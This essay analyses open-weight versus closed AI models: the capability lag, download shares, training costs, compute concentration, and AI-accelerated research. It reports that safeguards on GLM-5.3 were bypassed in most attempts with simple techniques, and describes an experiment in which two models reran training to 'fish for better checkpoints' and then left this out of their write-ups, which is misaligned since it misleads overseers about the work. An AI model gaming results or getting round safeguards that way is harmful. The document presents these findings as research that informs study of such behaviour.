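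Developers share code somewhat more freely. According to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, Moonshot published a detailed technical report and three of its infrastructure tools along with the weights. Other developers can learn a lot from these, but nobody could repeat the training without the data.

The maker usually also keeps the intermediate versions, or checkpoints, which Zuckerberg wants to offer the government. A checkpoint from before post-training is often a better starting point for someone who wants a model with a different character, because there is less to undo. Some of the maker's choices are hard to change in the finished model. For example, Muse Glimmer always writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the owner can adjust how much it writes but has no setting to turn this off.

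Meta also kept Muse Spark, the model it distilled to make Muse Glimmer, which it describes as generally more capable than Glimmer. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Meta has promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 as well, but people who downloaded Muse Glimmer have no say in whether it keeps that promise. The staff who know which experiments failed, and why, also stay with Meta whatever it publishes.

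### Copying and making

Orwell asked how difficult a weapon was to manufacture. For AI models, the answer depends on whether one is copying a released model, which is trivial, or making a new one, which is very expensive. This distinction did not arise for rifles, because each additional rifle had to be manufactured.

Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, Muse Glimmer takes a little more than two minutes to download and Kimi K3 takes about three and a half hours. K3 fits on a pocket-sized 2-terabyte drive.

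Training a model takes far more computation than running it. A common rule of thumb is that training needs about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on K3's predecessor, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, so training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations by this rule. An H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed would need about two million hours to perform them. At Hyperstack's price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $4 million.

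That figure covers only one successful pre-training run of a model from 2025. It excludes failed experiments, post-training, data and salaries, and K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as that model. Bengio and colleagues' estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system is closer to what a developer has to raise. The largest companies spend far more on AI as a whole. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) cites reported capital spending by Meta of $60 billion to $65 billion.

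The split changes what Orwell's rule implies. Because models are so easy to copy, one willing developer can supply the whole world, and nobody has to build another factory or smuggle goods across a border. In this respect AI models suit ordinary people better than rifles did. But copying a model doesn't make it better, and a large model is still expensive to run even if copying it is free.

### Is "open" AI open only in name?

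In 2024 David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that "open" AI does little to change who holds power. They argued that building AI depends on computing power, data, labor and software frameworks, which a few large companies control however they license their weights. Openness can even strengthen these companies, because outsiders improve their products for free and learn to use their tools. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, which Widder co-wrote, made the same point in 2026, citing PyTorch, a free framework whose owner can influence how everybody else designs models. Some critics use the term "open washing" for calling AI open while keeping this kind of control.

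This criticism has held up well for the making of models, but newer figures complicate the idea that openness changes nothing about who has influence. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues tracked. By 2025 their share was marginal, and the share of developers outside the top twenty had grown from about 20 percent to more than half. Downloads then began to concentrate again, this time around Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team took 14 percent in the latest year of the study.

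These shares cover only open models. Longpre and colleagues also cite research that found closed models had 80 percent of all usage and 95 percent of revenue. Most downloads are of small models. The average downloaded model in 2025 had 20.8 billion parameters, but the median had only 406 million, about a seventieth the size of Muse Glimmer. A minority of users with strong hardware raises the average.

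Foster accepts much of the criticism but replies that even partial openness lets outsiders learn, cut their costs and build up skills, and that rivalry among the leading companies may keep such benefits coming. Widder, Whittaker and West are mainly concerned with who can build AI and steer the industry. For Orwell's purposes, a more direct reply is that someone who runs a model on their own machine has a narrower but real independence, because they can keep using it after the maker changes its mind and alter it without asking. Who owns PyTorch matters little to the East African farmers Mozilla describes, who can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal because the model is stored on the phone.

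It is harder to say how many people enjoy that independence. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, points out that the free software movement set out to free computer users but ended up freeing developers. Open-weight models could easily go the same way, and the best adoption figures are about developers. A survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData found that 79 percent of developers used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both.

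Yet open models reached production, meaning regular use in a working product or service, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla blames poor tooling. The most common complaints were about the cost of infrastructure (27 percent), security and compliance (26 percent), and maintenance (24 percent), while only 17 percent of respondents complained that the models performed too badly. Larger companies did no better with open models than smaller ones, which suggests that money alone wouldn't close the gap. Meta's instructions for Muse Glimmer describe one difficulty of running a model. If the owner divides the available memory among too many simultaneous requests, the model can run out of room and return neither an answer nor an error message.

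Many users avoid this work by letting somebody else run the model. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, by Mozilla's count. Longpre and colleagues warn that OpenRouter's customers are not typical, so the figure is weak evidence about the market as a whole. But these customers get part of what an owner gets. If one host raises its price or turns them away, they can switch to another that runs the same weights, and the maker cannot stop them by closing its own service. They still need a host willing to serve them, and every host operates under some government's law.

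## The gap between open and closed models

Owners and hosts can run only the models that developers publish, and the best of these have consistently trailed the best closed ones. Researchers usually measure this gap as the open-closed lag, the time since a closed model first reached the level of today's best open-weight model. Most estimates from 2026 fall between three and seven months. They vary with the date, the skill tested and the rule for deciding when one model has matched another.

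### How researchers measure the lag

A model can write excellent code but perform poorly on long documents, so measuring how far open models lag overall requires a score that covers many skills. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date when the best available model was not significantly better. The lag for each day was the time since that date, and it averaged four months. Epoch's average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

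The result depends heavily on how Epoch defines "significantly better." ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This rule is lenient, since an open model that loses in 90 percent of them still counts as level. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Scott Alexander also puts the lag at about six months in Astral Codex Ten, and thinks it has been stable for several years. The four-month and six-month estimates may therefore differ partly because they define a match differently.

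METR, an independent evaluator, rates tasks, usually in software, by how long a skilled person needs to do them, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, that length is about 12 hours. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found open models 4.4 months behind closed ones.

Stronger closed models have appeared since, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and so have stronger open ones. The newest figures are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparing models over time. On December 3, Fable 5.2 led the index at 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

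When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, the lag was 64 days. It grew to 93 because 29 days passed without a better open model. The lag is at a low point on launch day, so an average over every day, like Epoch's, will tend to be higher. Raschka's launch-day figures also show no steady decline. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026.

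*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) got its date by extending a trend line through the lags on an earlier Artificial Analysis index until the gap reached zero. Dborin didn't trust the line, because the average lag on 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

### From months to capability

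An open model can match a closed model's score within a few months and still be much weaker than the closed leader, if the leader has just made a jump. According to the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level. But the closed leader, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. Epoch estimated the average gap in the first five months of 2026 at 8 ECI points (90 percent confidence interval, 7 to 11), roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

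METR's measure makes the conversion easier, because task lengths have grown exponentially:

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

In Mozilla's fit, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 (2^0.8) times as long as open models can. If the best closed model completes 12-hour tasks half the time, the best open one does the same for tasks of about seven hours.

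The same lag leaves a larger gap in task length when progress is faster. If closed models doubled their task length every 3.9 months, a 4.4-month lag would give a ratio of 2^(4.4/3.9), or about 2.2, and the open model would manage only five and a half hours. Mozilla estimates that 3.9 months is the doubling time for open models, which means open models have been improving faster than closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Dborin's line is a good reason not to count on that.

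### Where open models match and where they trail

Open models do best in coding. Kimi K3 debuted in first place on a leaderboard where developers compare website code without knowing which model wrote it. On a test of command-line work, K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. The gap was wider on real software-engineering tasks, where K3 scored 81.2 and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.6. Mozilla, which collected these results, warns that the models' developers ran most of the tests themselves. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

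The gap is wider in professional knowledge work, where Fable 5 leads K3 by 92 Elo points. That lead implies that graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 percent of the time. Open models have more trouble with long documents. When models had to find several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 percent. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were also about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that involved checking furniture assembly from photographs.

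In hacking, open models can lag further behind closed ones on longer tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so its average result matched a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and it couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a hacking skill or failed to keep track of a long plan.

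Open models had still gained ground from most of 2025, when AISI measured lags of six to ten months. By October 2026 the best open model for hacking was GLM-5.3, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it six to seven months behind closed models. Single tests can make an open model look stronger. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding software flaws on one benchmark, but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

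Open models' lower prices make up for some of their weakness. A full attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with $85 could run DeepSeek's model about seventy times. The extra attempts help if failures are random, but not if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

### Models the public cannot use

All these figures compare open models with closed models that anyone can pay to use. Epoch thinks its estimate probably understates the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Epoch also scores only models with enough public test results, and leading companies don't always release their most capable models. For example, Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as "unreleased" and gives it no score.

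The time a company holds a model back before release adds to the lag of open models. If open models are four months behind what the public can buy, and the company had its model for two months before selling it, open models are six months behind what exists. Outsiders seldom know how long a company held a model before release.

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, because the model could build complete, sophisticated attacks on software by itself. Through this program, Project Glasswing, defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had anything similar. In July AISI would not predict whether open models would repeat this jump. By September 29 they largely had, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building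 complete attacks. The paper comes from employees of Anthropic, which competes with open models, and similar strength in one skill does not make two models equal. Still, the selected organizations had a head start of only about five months.

Governments can be among those with early access. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested the model from November 10 to 13, before OpenAI launched it, with its cyber safeguards switched off. A safety test differs from police or intelligence work, but this one shows that a state body can get a model earlier and with fewer restrictions than the public.

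A closed model may also refuse a task it is able to do, while anyone running an open model can remove its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. For tasks that closed models refuse, an open model may be the most capable one an ordinary person can use, even though a government could have a much better one.

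### When a few months matter

How much the lag matters depends on what the model is used for. If a tenant wants help understanding a lease, an open model is enough once it can explain the lease reliably, because the lease doesn't get harder when a better model comes out. The tenant depends on absolute capability, meaning what a model can do, and open models keep improving on that measure whatever happens at the frontier. Mozilla reads the METR data as showing that both open and closed models can do tasks under eight hours and neither can do tasks over twelve, so the lag matters only in between. The cutoffs are less sharp than that, because a model fails half the time on tasks at its 50 percent length, but much everyday work takes far less than eight hours.

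In a contest, the outcome depends on how capable a model is compared with whatever the other side has. An open model that explains leases perfectly may not be enough for a tenant if the landlord uses a stronger model to find weaknesses in the tenant's case. A small difference in general ability can then decide the result.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, shows how sudden the change can be. The UK institute tested whether three OpenAI models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted weakness. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The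 median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, and AISI published a separate study of GPT-6 Astra on September 28. GPT-5.6 Sol came between the two, so at most about five months separated a model that never got in from one that always did. Open models typically trail closed ones by about as long. In that time, one side could have a reliable way into a network while the other had none, even if a general index showed their models close together.

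The test only partly resembled a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI also did not test any open models on it, so the result does not show how far behind they are on such a task.

Someone using a model that trails the best can still beat a slow opponent. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The attacker only had to finish before the update arrived. Similarly, a citizen with an open model might do well against an overworked local office but badly against an intelligence agency, because the lag behind the frontier matters only to the extent that the opponent uses frontier models.

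### What could close or widen the gap

Distillation is one way for followers to catch up. A developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers to large numbers of questions or tasks. This doesn't require the stronger model's weights, and it avoids much of the costly trial and error that went into producing them.

A follower may need relatively little compute, according to Epoch's records. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶, about 86 times as many, yet K2.5 has a slightly higher ECI score. GPT-5 scores a little higher than K2.5 and took perhaps eleven times as much compute. Better training methods explain some of the difference in compute and distillation may explain some, but these figures aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

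Distillation can shorten the lag but cannot by itself put a follower ahead, because the stronger model must already exist and the follower must be able to query it. A company can block accounts that send a suspicious number of queries, or withhold its best model from the public. If more companies restrict models as Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, open developers will have less to learn from, and the public will be less able to tell how large the gap is.

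Export controls on chips could also widen the gap. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. He also said the company had obtained servers with NVIDIA's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models," according to Stan (2026), in *White House*. If he is right, K3 shows what a Chinese developer can do with restricted chips, and stricter enforcement might slow its successors. Otherwise, the controls have held Chinese developers back less than US officials hoped.

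The lag also depends on whether the developers of the best open models, most of which are Chinese companies, keep releasing the weights. They have commercial reasons to do so. Foreign customers who would hesitate to send their data to China can run the models themselves, and foreign hosts can run them on chips that a Chinese company has trouble buying. Releasing free weights also attracts attention to a company that would struggle to sell a second-best model at full price.

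These reasons probably weaken as a developer approaches the frontier, because its models become worth charging for and other companies that host them take some of its customers. Alibaba already publishes many of its Qwen models but offers Qwen3-Max, one of its largest, only through a paid API. An open developer might therefore have the strongest reason to stop releasing its weights once it has caught up with the closed leaders.

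American developers would not fully replace the Chinese ones. On December 3 the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier. By Raschka's measure it was 177 days behind the leading closed models, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

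## Computing power as the scarce resource

The open-closed lag compares one model with another, but what people can do with a model also depends on how many copies they can run. Compute limits that number, as well as who can train a frontier model and who can run the experiments that lead to the next one.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI compares different kinds of AI chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips with the same peak speed. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Probably only 12 to 16 million of these were running then, because new chips take months to install. The last row of the table is the rented setup on which Hyperstack ran Kimi K3.

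| Holder | H100-equivalents | Owner or renter |
|---|---|---|
| World total, chips sold | about 20 million | |
| Google | about 5 million | owner |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | owner |
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | renter |
| Anthropic | probably 1 million or more | renter |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | mostly owner |
| One user of Kimi K3 | 32 | renter |

Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All other companies, universities and governments owned at most 29 percent. Nobody seems to know how much of this belongs to governments. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* has a category for China, but it covers companies based there and leaves out smuggled chips. The data also don't show where chips are located, and American companies often build data centers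 abroad.

Most leading developers don't own the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Anthropic has also agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent data centers. Companies that own chips don't necessarily use all of them for frontier AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), which tracks use separately from ownership, notes that much of Google's compute is unavailable to its AI lab because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other products.

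Compute is therefore concentrated in a few companies rather than in governments. A government can buy or rent from these companies, and the American government also has legal authority over them. Most other governments are customers of foreign suppliers, much like a large business. Orwell thought only three or four countries could make the atomic bomb, and similarly few countries have companies that own large numbers of AI chips. In this respect, compute favors a few states over all the others as much as it favors states over citizens.

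The five developers with the most compute still used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, image generators, scientific models and smaller companies' language models, including open-weight ones. This leaves room for other buyers, but perhaps not for long. In a hypothetical scenario from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their supply every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent within five.

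### The cost of training

Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, but Epoch's estimates of the number of operations allow a rough calculation. Training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the same assumptions that gave about $4 million for Kimi K2, this required about 350 million chip-hours, or $700 million. A single H100 would need about 40,000 years to complete the run, while OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have completed it in about nine days.

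The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, while chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective annually. Extrapolating both trends gives a cost of $2 billion to $3 billion for such a run in mid-2026, but Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025.

Any large government and dozens of companies could afford $3 billion, but no university or citizens' group could. Staying at the frontier costs much more, because a developer also has to pay for failed experiments, customers' use of its models and the next run. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 percent of the world's economic output.

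Revenue pays for a growing part of the spending on compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. More revenue buys more compute, which helps a company make better models and earn more. This cycle is weaker for open-weight developers because other companies that host their models take some of the income.

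Developers who follow the frontier need less money than those who lead it. A model like Kimi K2 might cost tens of millions of dollars in total, which a wealthy foundation or a small country could afford. Either could supply people with models some distance behind the frontier, but couldn't expect to lead.

### Identical weights, unequal compute

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows what a large number of copies of an AI model can do. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow could break down. In September 2026, OpenAI set its agents to work on this and other famous problems. About 10,000 agents proved in 88 hours that a smooth flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the model they used as advanced and not available to the public.

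The amount of work that identical agents do is roughly:

work done ≈ number of copies × speed of each × time

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. The true figure may be lower, because OpenAI gave 10,000 as the maximum. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens to reach the proof. If all 10,000 ran the whole time, each averaged about 41 tokens per second. That is slower than Muse Glimmer on a top consumer graphics card, so OpenAI's advantage was a much better model and thousands of copies of it.

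If OpenAI had published the weights, someone who could run one copy at that speed would have lacked only OpenAI's compute, but would have needed until about 2126 to do the same amount of work. With a hundred copies, they would have needed a year.

Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, the best OpenAI model then on sale. The 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes account for $6.5 million of that. OpenAI used a stronger model that it doesn't sell, and its executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars," according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At Moonshot's price for Kimi K3, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost just under $2 million. Few households have that much, but many universities, cities and companies do. One such effort is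 much easier to afford than a frontier training run, as long as somebody is willing to sell the compute. A state, unlike a citizen, can pay for such efforts week after week, on hundreds of questions at once.

More copies help only to the extent that a task divides. If a fraction *p* of the work can be split among *N* copies and the rest has to happen in sequence, the whole job goes faster by a factor of at most:

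1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *N*)

Under Amdahl's law, the share of a job that can't be split limits how much faster extra copies can finish it. If 99 percent of the work can be split, 10,000 copies finish about 99 times as fast as one, but if only 90 percent can be split, they finish about 10 times as fast and most of the hardware sits idle. Copies also have to coordinate. The Navier–Stokes agents sent each other 2.7 million messages, about one per agent every 20 minutes.

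Mathematics suits large numbers of agents because they can try many routes to a proof at once, and software can check whether one has worked. If each independent attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one success. Without a reliable check, somebody would have to search through thousands of failed attempts to find a correct proof.

The same arithmetic applies to computer security. Imagine that a clinic and a hostile intelligence agency both use Kimi K3 to look for flaws in the clinic's software, which has 1,000 parts, and that one server takes a day to examine each part. The clinic rents one server for about $40,000 a month and needs almost three years to finish. The agency rents 1,000 servers and finishes in a day with the same model, and it only has to find one flaw that the clinic hasn't fixed.

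The clinic does have some advantages. Once the agency has examined all 1,000 parts, extra servers add little. If 1,000 clinics use the same software, they can divide the search among themselves, and a repair that one of them finds protects them all. But the clinics have to know about each other and cooperate, whereas the agency only has to pay for more servers.

### Do falling prices spread power?

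One objection is that compute is expensive only for now. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown called the Navier–Stokes run a "very expensive process" but added that running costs tend to fall, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, which means it halved about every 7.6 months.

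If the price of GPT-6 Astra's level of ability fell just as fast, 130 billion tokens would cost about $108,000 after 45 months and $1,000 after eight years. Chips that provided 30 percent more computing per dollar each year would have cut the price by a factor of about 2.7 in 45 months, so better chips cannot explain most of the past decline. The remaining factor of 22 must come from smaller models that do the same work, more efficient software and lower profit margins.

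The trend could slow. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla records as the first list-price increase for an open model. Hourly chip rental prices had already risen about 30 percent that year, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic.

Falling prices don't change the ratio between two budgets. If a citizen spends $100 and a government spends $100 million, the government can buy a million times as much compute, even after the price halves. The gap can also widen as budgets change. OpenAI tripled its spending on compute in 2026, so a household that spent the same amount in both years fell behind OpenAI by a factor of three, even though it got more compute for its money.

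However, the difference in results can shrink even if the ratio stays the same. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. A citizen who can afford one attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, and a government that can afford 1,000 is practically certain to succeed. After a 60-fold fall in price, the citizen can afford 60 attempts and has a 95 percent chance. The government can afford 60,000, still 1,000 times as many, but it was already practically certain to succeed.

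This works for problems that have an answer, such as repairing a known fault, but not for contests. If a government uses its extra attempts to build a better attack, the citizen needs a better defense, and more compute may never stop helping. Cheap compute therefore gives people capabilities they keep whatever the state does, but it protects them much less in an open-ended contest with a richer opponent.

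### Using a model and improving it

Until about a decade ago, some people who worried about AI expected the key to powerful AI to be an algorithm. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recalls that this was why he objected in 2016 to OpenAI's original plan to be open. If an algorithm were all anybody needed, anyone with an open model could run their own frontier laboratory. Instead, improving a model turned out to require enormous amounts of compute, which Alexander found less frightening.

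Part of this compute goes into experiments, in which researchers try changes to the data, the training method or the design of the model, usually on a small scale first. Small experiments can cost as little as a few thousand dollars, so outsiders can still contribute ideas. But a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to train a large one. If research and training take more than half of OpenAI's compute budget, as they can at a major developer, they cost the company over $25 billion in 2026, many times the estimated cost of one frontier training run.

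AI is now speeding up this research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week study of Anthropic in which METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of it. The estimated speedup factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

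Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, if the finding is roughly right, a company with a strong unreleased model and a million chips can use both to move further ahead. Its competitors can also use AI in their research, but usually only models that are sold or published.

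Zuckerberg acknowledges an extreme version of this problem in the essay that Meta published in August 2026. He supposes that an AI system learns to improve itself and finds ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. Running on a fraction of the world's compute, it could then have more effective compute than everybody else combined. The fraction can be surprisingly small. If the system has a share *s* of the world's compute and uses it *m* times as efficiently as others do, its share of effective compute is:

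*ms* ÷ (*ms* + 1 − *s*)

With *m* at 100, a system with 1 percent of the world's compute would have slightly more than half of the effective total, and a system with 10 percent would have about 92 percent. OpenAI used an estimated 10 to 15 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

Zuckerberg answers that several companies might reach self-improvement at about the same time, and that Meta and others should build so much compute that most of it can keep serving people's own goals. This works if the self-improving system's discoveries quickly reach the rest of the world's computers, and Zuckerberg expects competitors to copy innovations within months. But if a company kept a 100-fold gain to itself, it could outmatch people who controlled 99 percent of the world's chips. Downloaded weights would not protect them, because the weights would predate the improvement.

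There is little evidence that AI can yet do this alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the paper describing it. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

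On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it slowed training considerably, and Epoch's figure fell to 15 percent after accounting for the slowdown and excluding lucky gains. Even that seemed to come from earlier methods the model had access to. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't help. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look good. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but its final write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's left them out.

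Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training but still didn't match its results. This suggests that they have trouble carrying out ideas, not just coming up with them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a report on two case studies from the same year, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that agents' successes on AI research benchmarks come from narrow tasks with easily checked answers, unlike much real research.

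Epoch's test doesn't contradict METR's finding, since AI can make human researchers faster long before it can replace them. The test was also small and covered only one invention. At $2 an hour, its 3,000 hours of chip time cost $6,000, and OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply those hours in about six seconds. A model with a frontier developer's resources could try many more ideas. Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress "exceptionally fast." In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

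It is even less clear what would happen if AI did replace human researchers. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, ask how much faster progress would be with a million AIs better than the best human researchers, and find that the debate rests on shaky data and assumptions. Much depends on whether better ideas can make up for fewer experiments. If they can, whoever first had such researchers might pull ahead even with a modest number of chips. Otherwise, the million AIs would spend most of their time waiting for chips to run experiments on, and progress would depend on who had the most compute.

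### Why chips are easier to control than files

Anyone who has a published model can copy it, but a chip can be in only one place at a time, and more chips have to come from a manufacturer. Very few companies design advanced AI chips, and they have few large customers. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA has disclosed that its four or five biggest buyers provided about half of its data center revenue between 2024 and 2026. This is one reason outsiders can use financial reports to estimate how many chips each company has.

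Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. A data center with 100,000 of them needs a power connection, cooling and a building that satellites can photograph. The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power by January 2026, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Chips also wear out and go out of date, so a buyer who loses access to new ones gradually falls behind.

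This makes compute a convenient point of control for governments. Zuckerberg credits American export controls on chips with slowing foreign developers. Control over chips is far from complete, as the American accusations against Moonshot suggest, and it is much weaker against small users. A government could easily find a frontier data center, but a computer running Muse Glimmer on one graphics card looks like any other gaming computer.

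People who need large amounts of compute are in a worse position because they usually have to rent it. A cloud company can close a customer's account in minutes, for its own reasons or on a government's orders, leaving the customer with the weights but nowhere to run them.

### If better algorithms needed less compute

All of this assumes that powerful AI will keep needing large numbers of chips, but nobody has shown that it must. If researchers found a method that needed a hundredth of the compute, a training run like Grok 4's would cost about $7 million instead of $700 million, and thousands of organizations could afford one. Kimi K2.5, which performed about as well as Grok 4 with far less training compute, is a partial example, although distillation may have helped.

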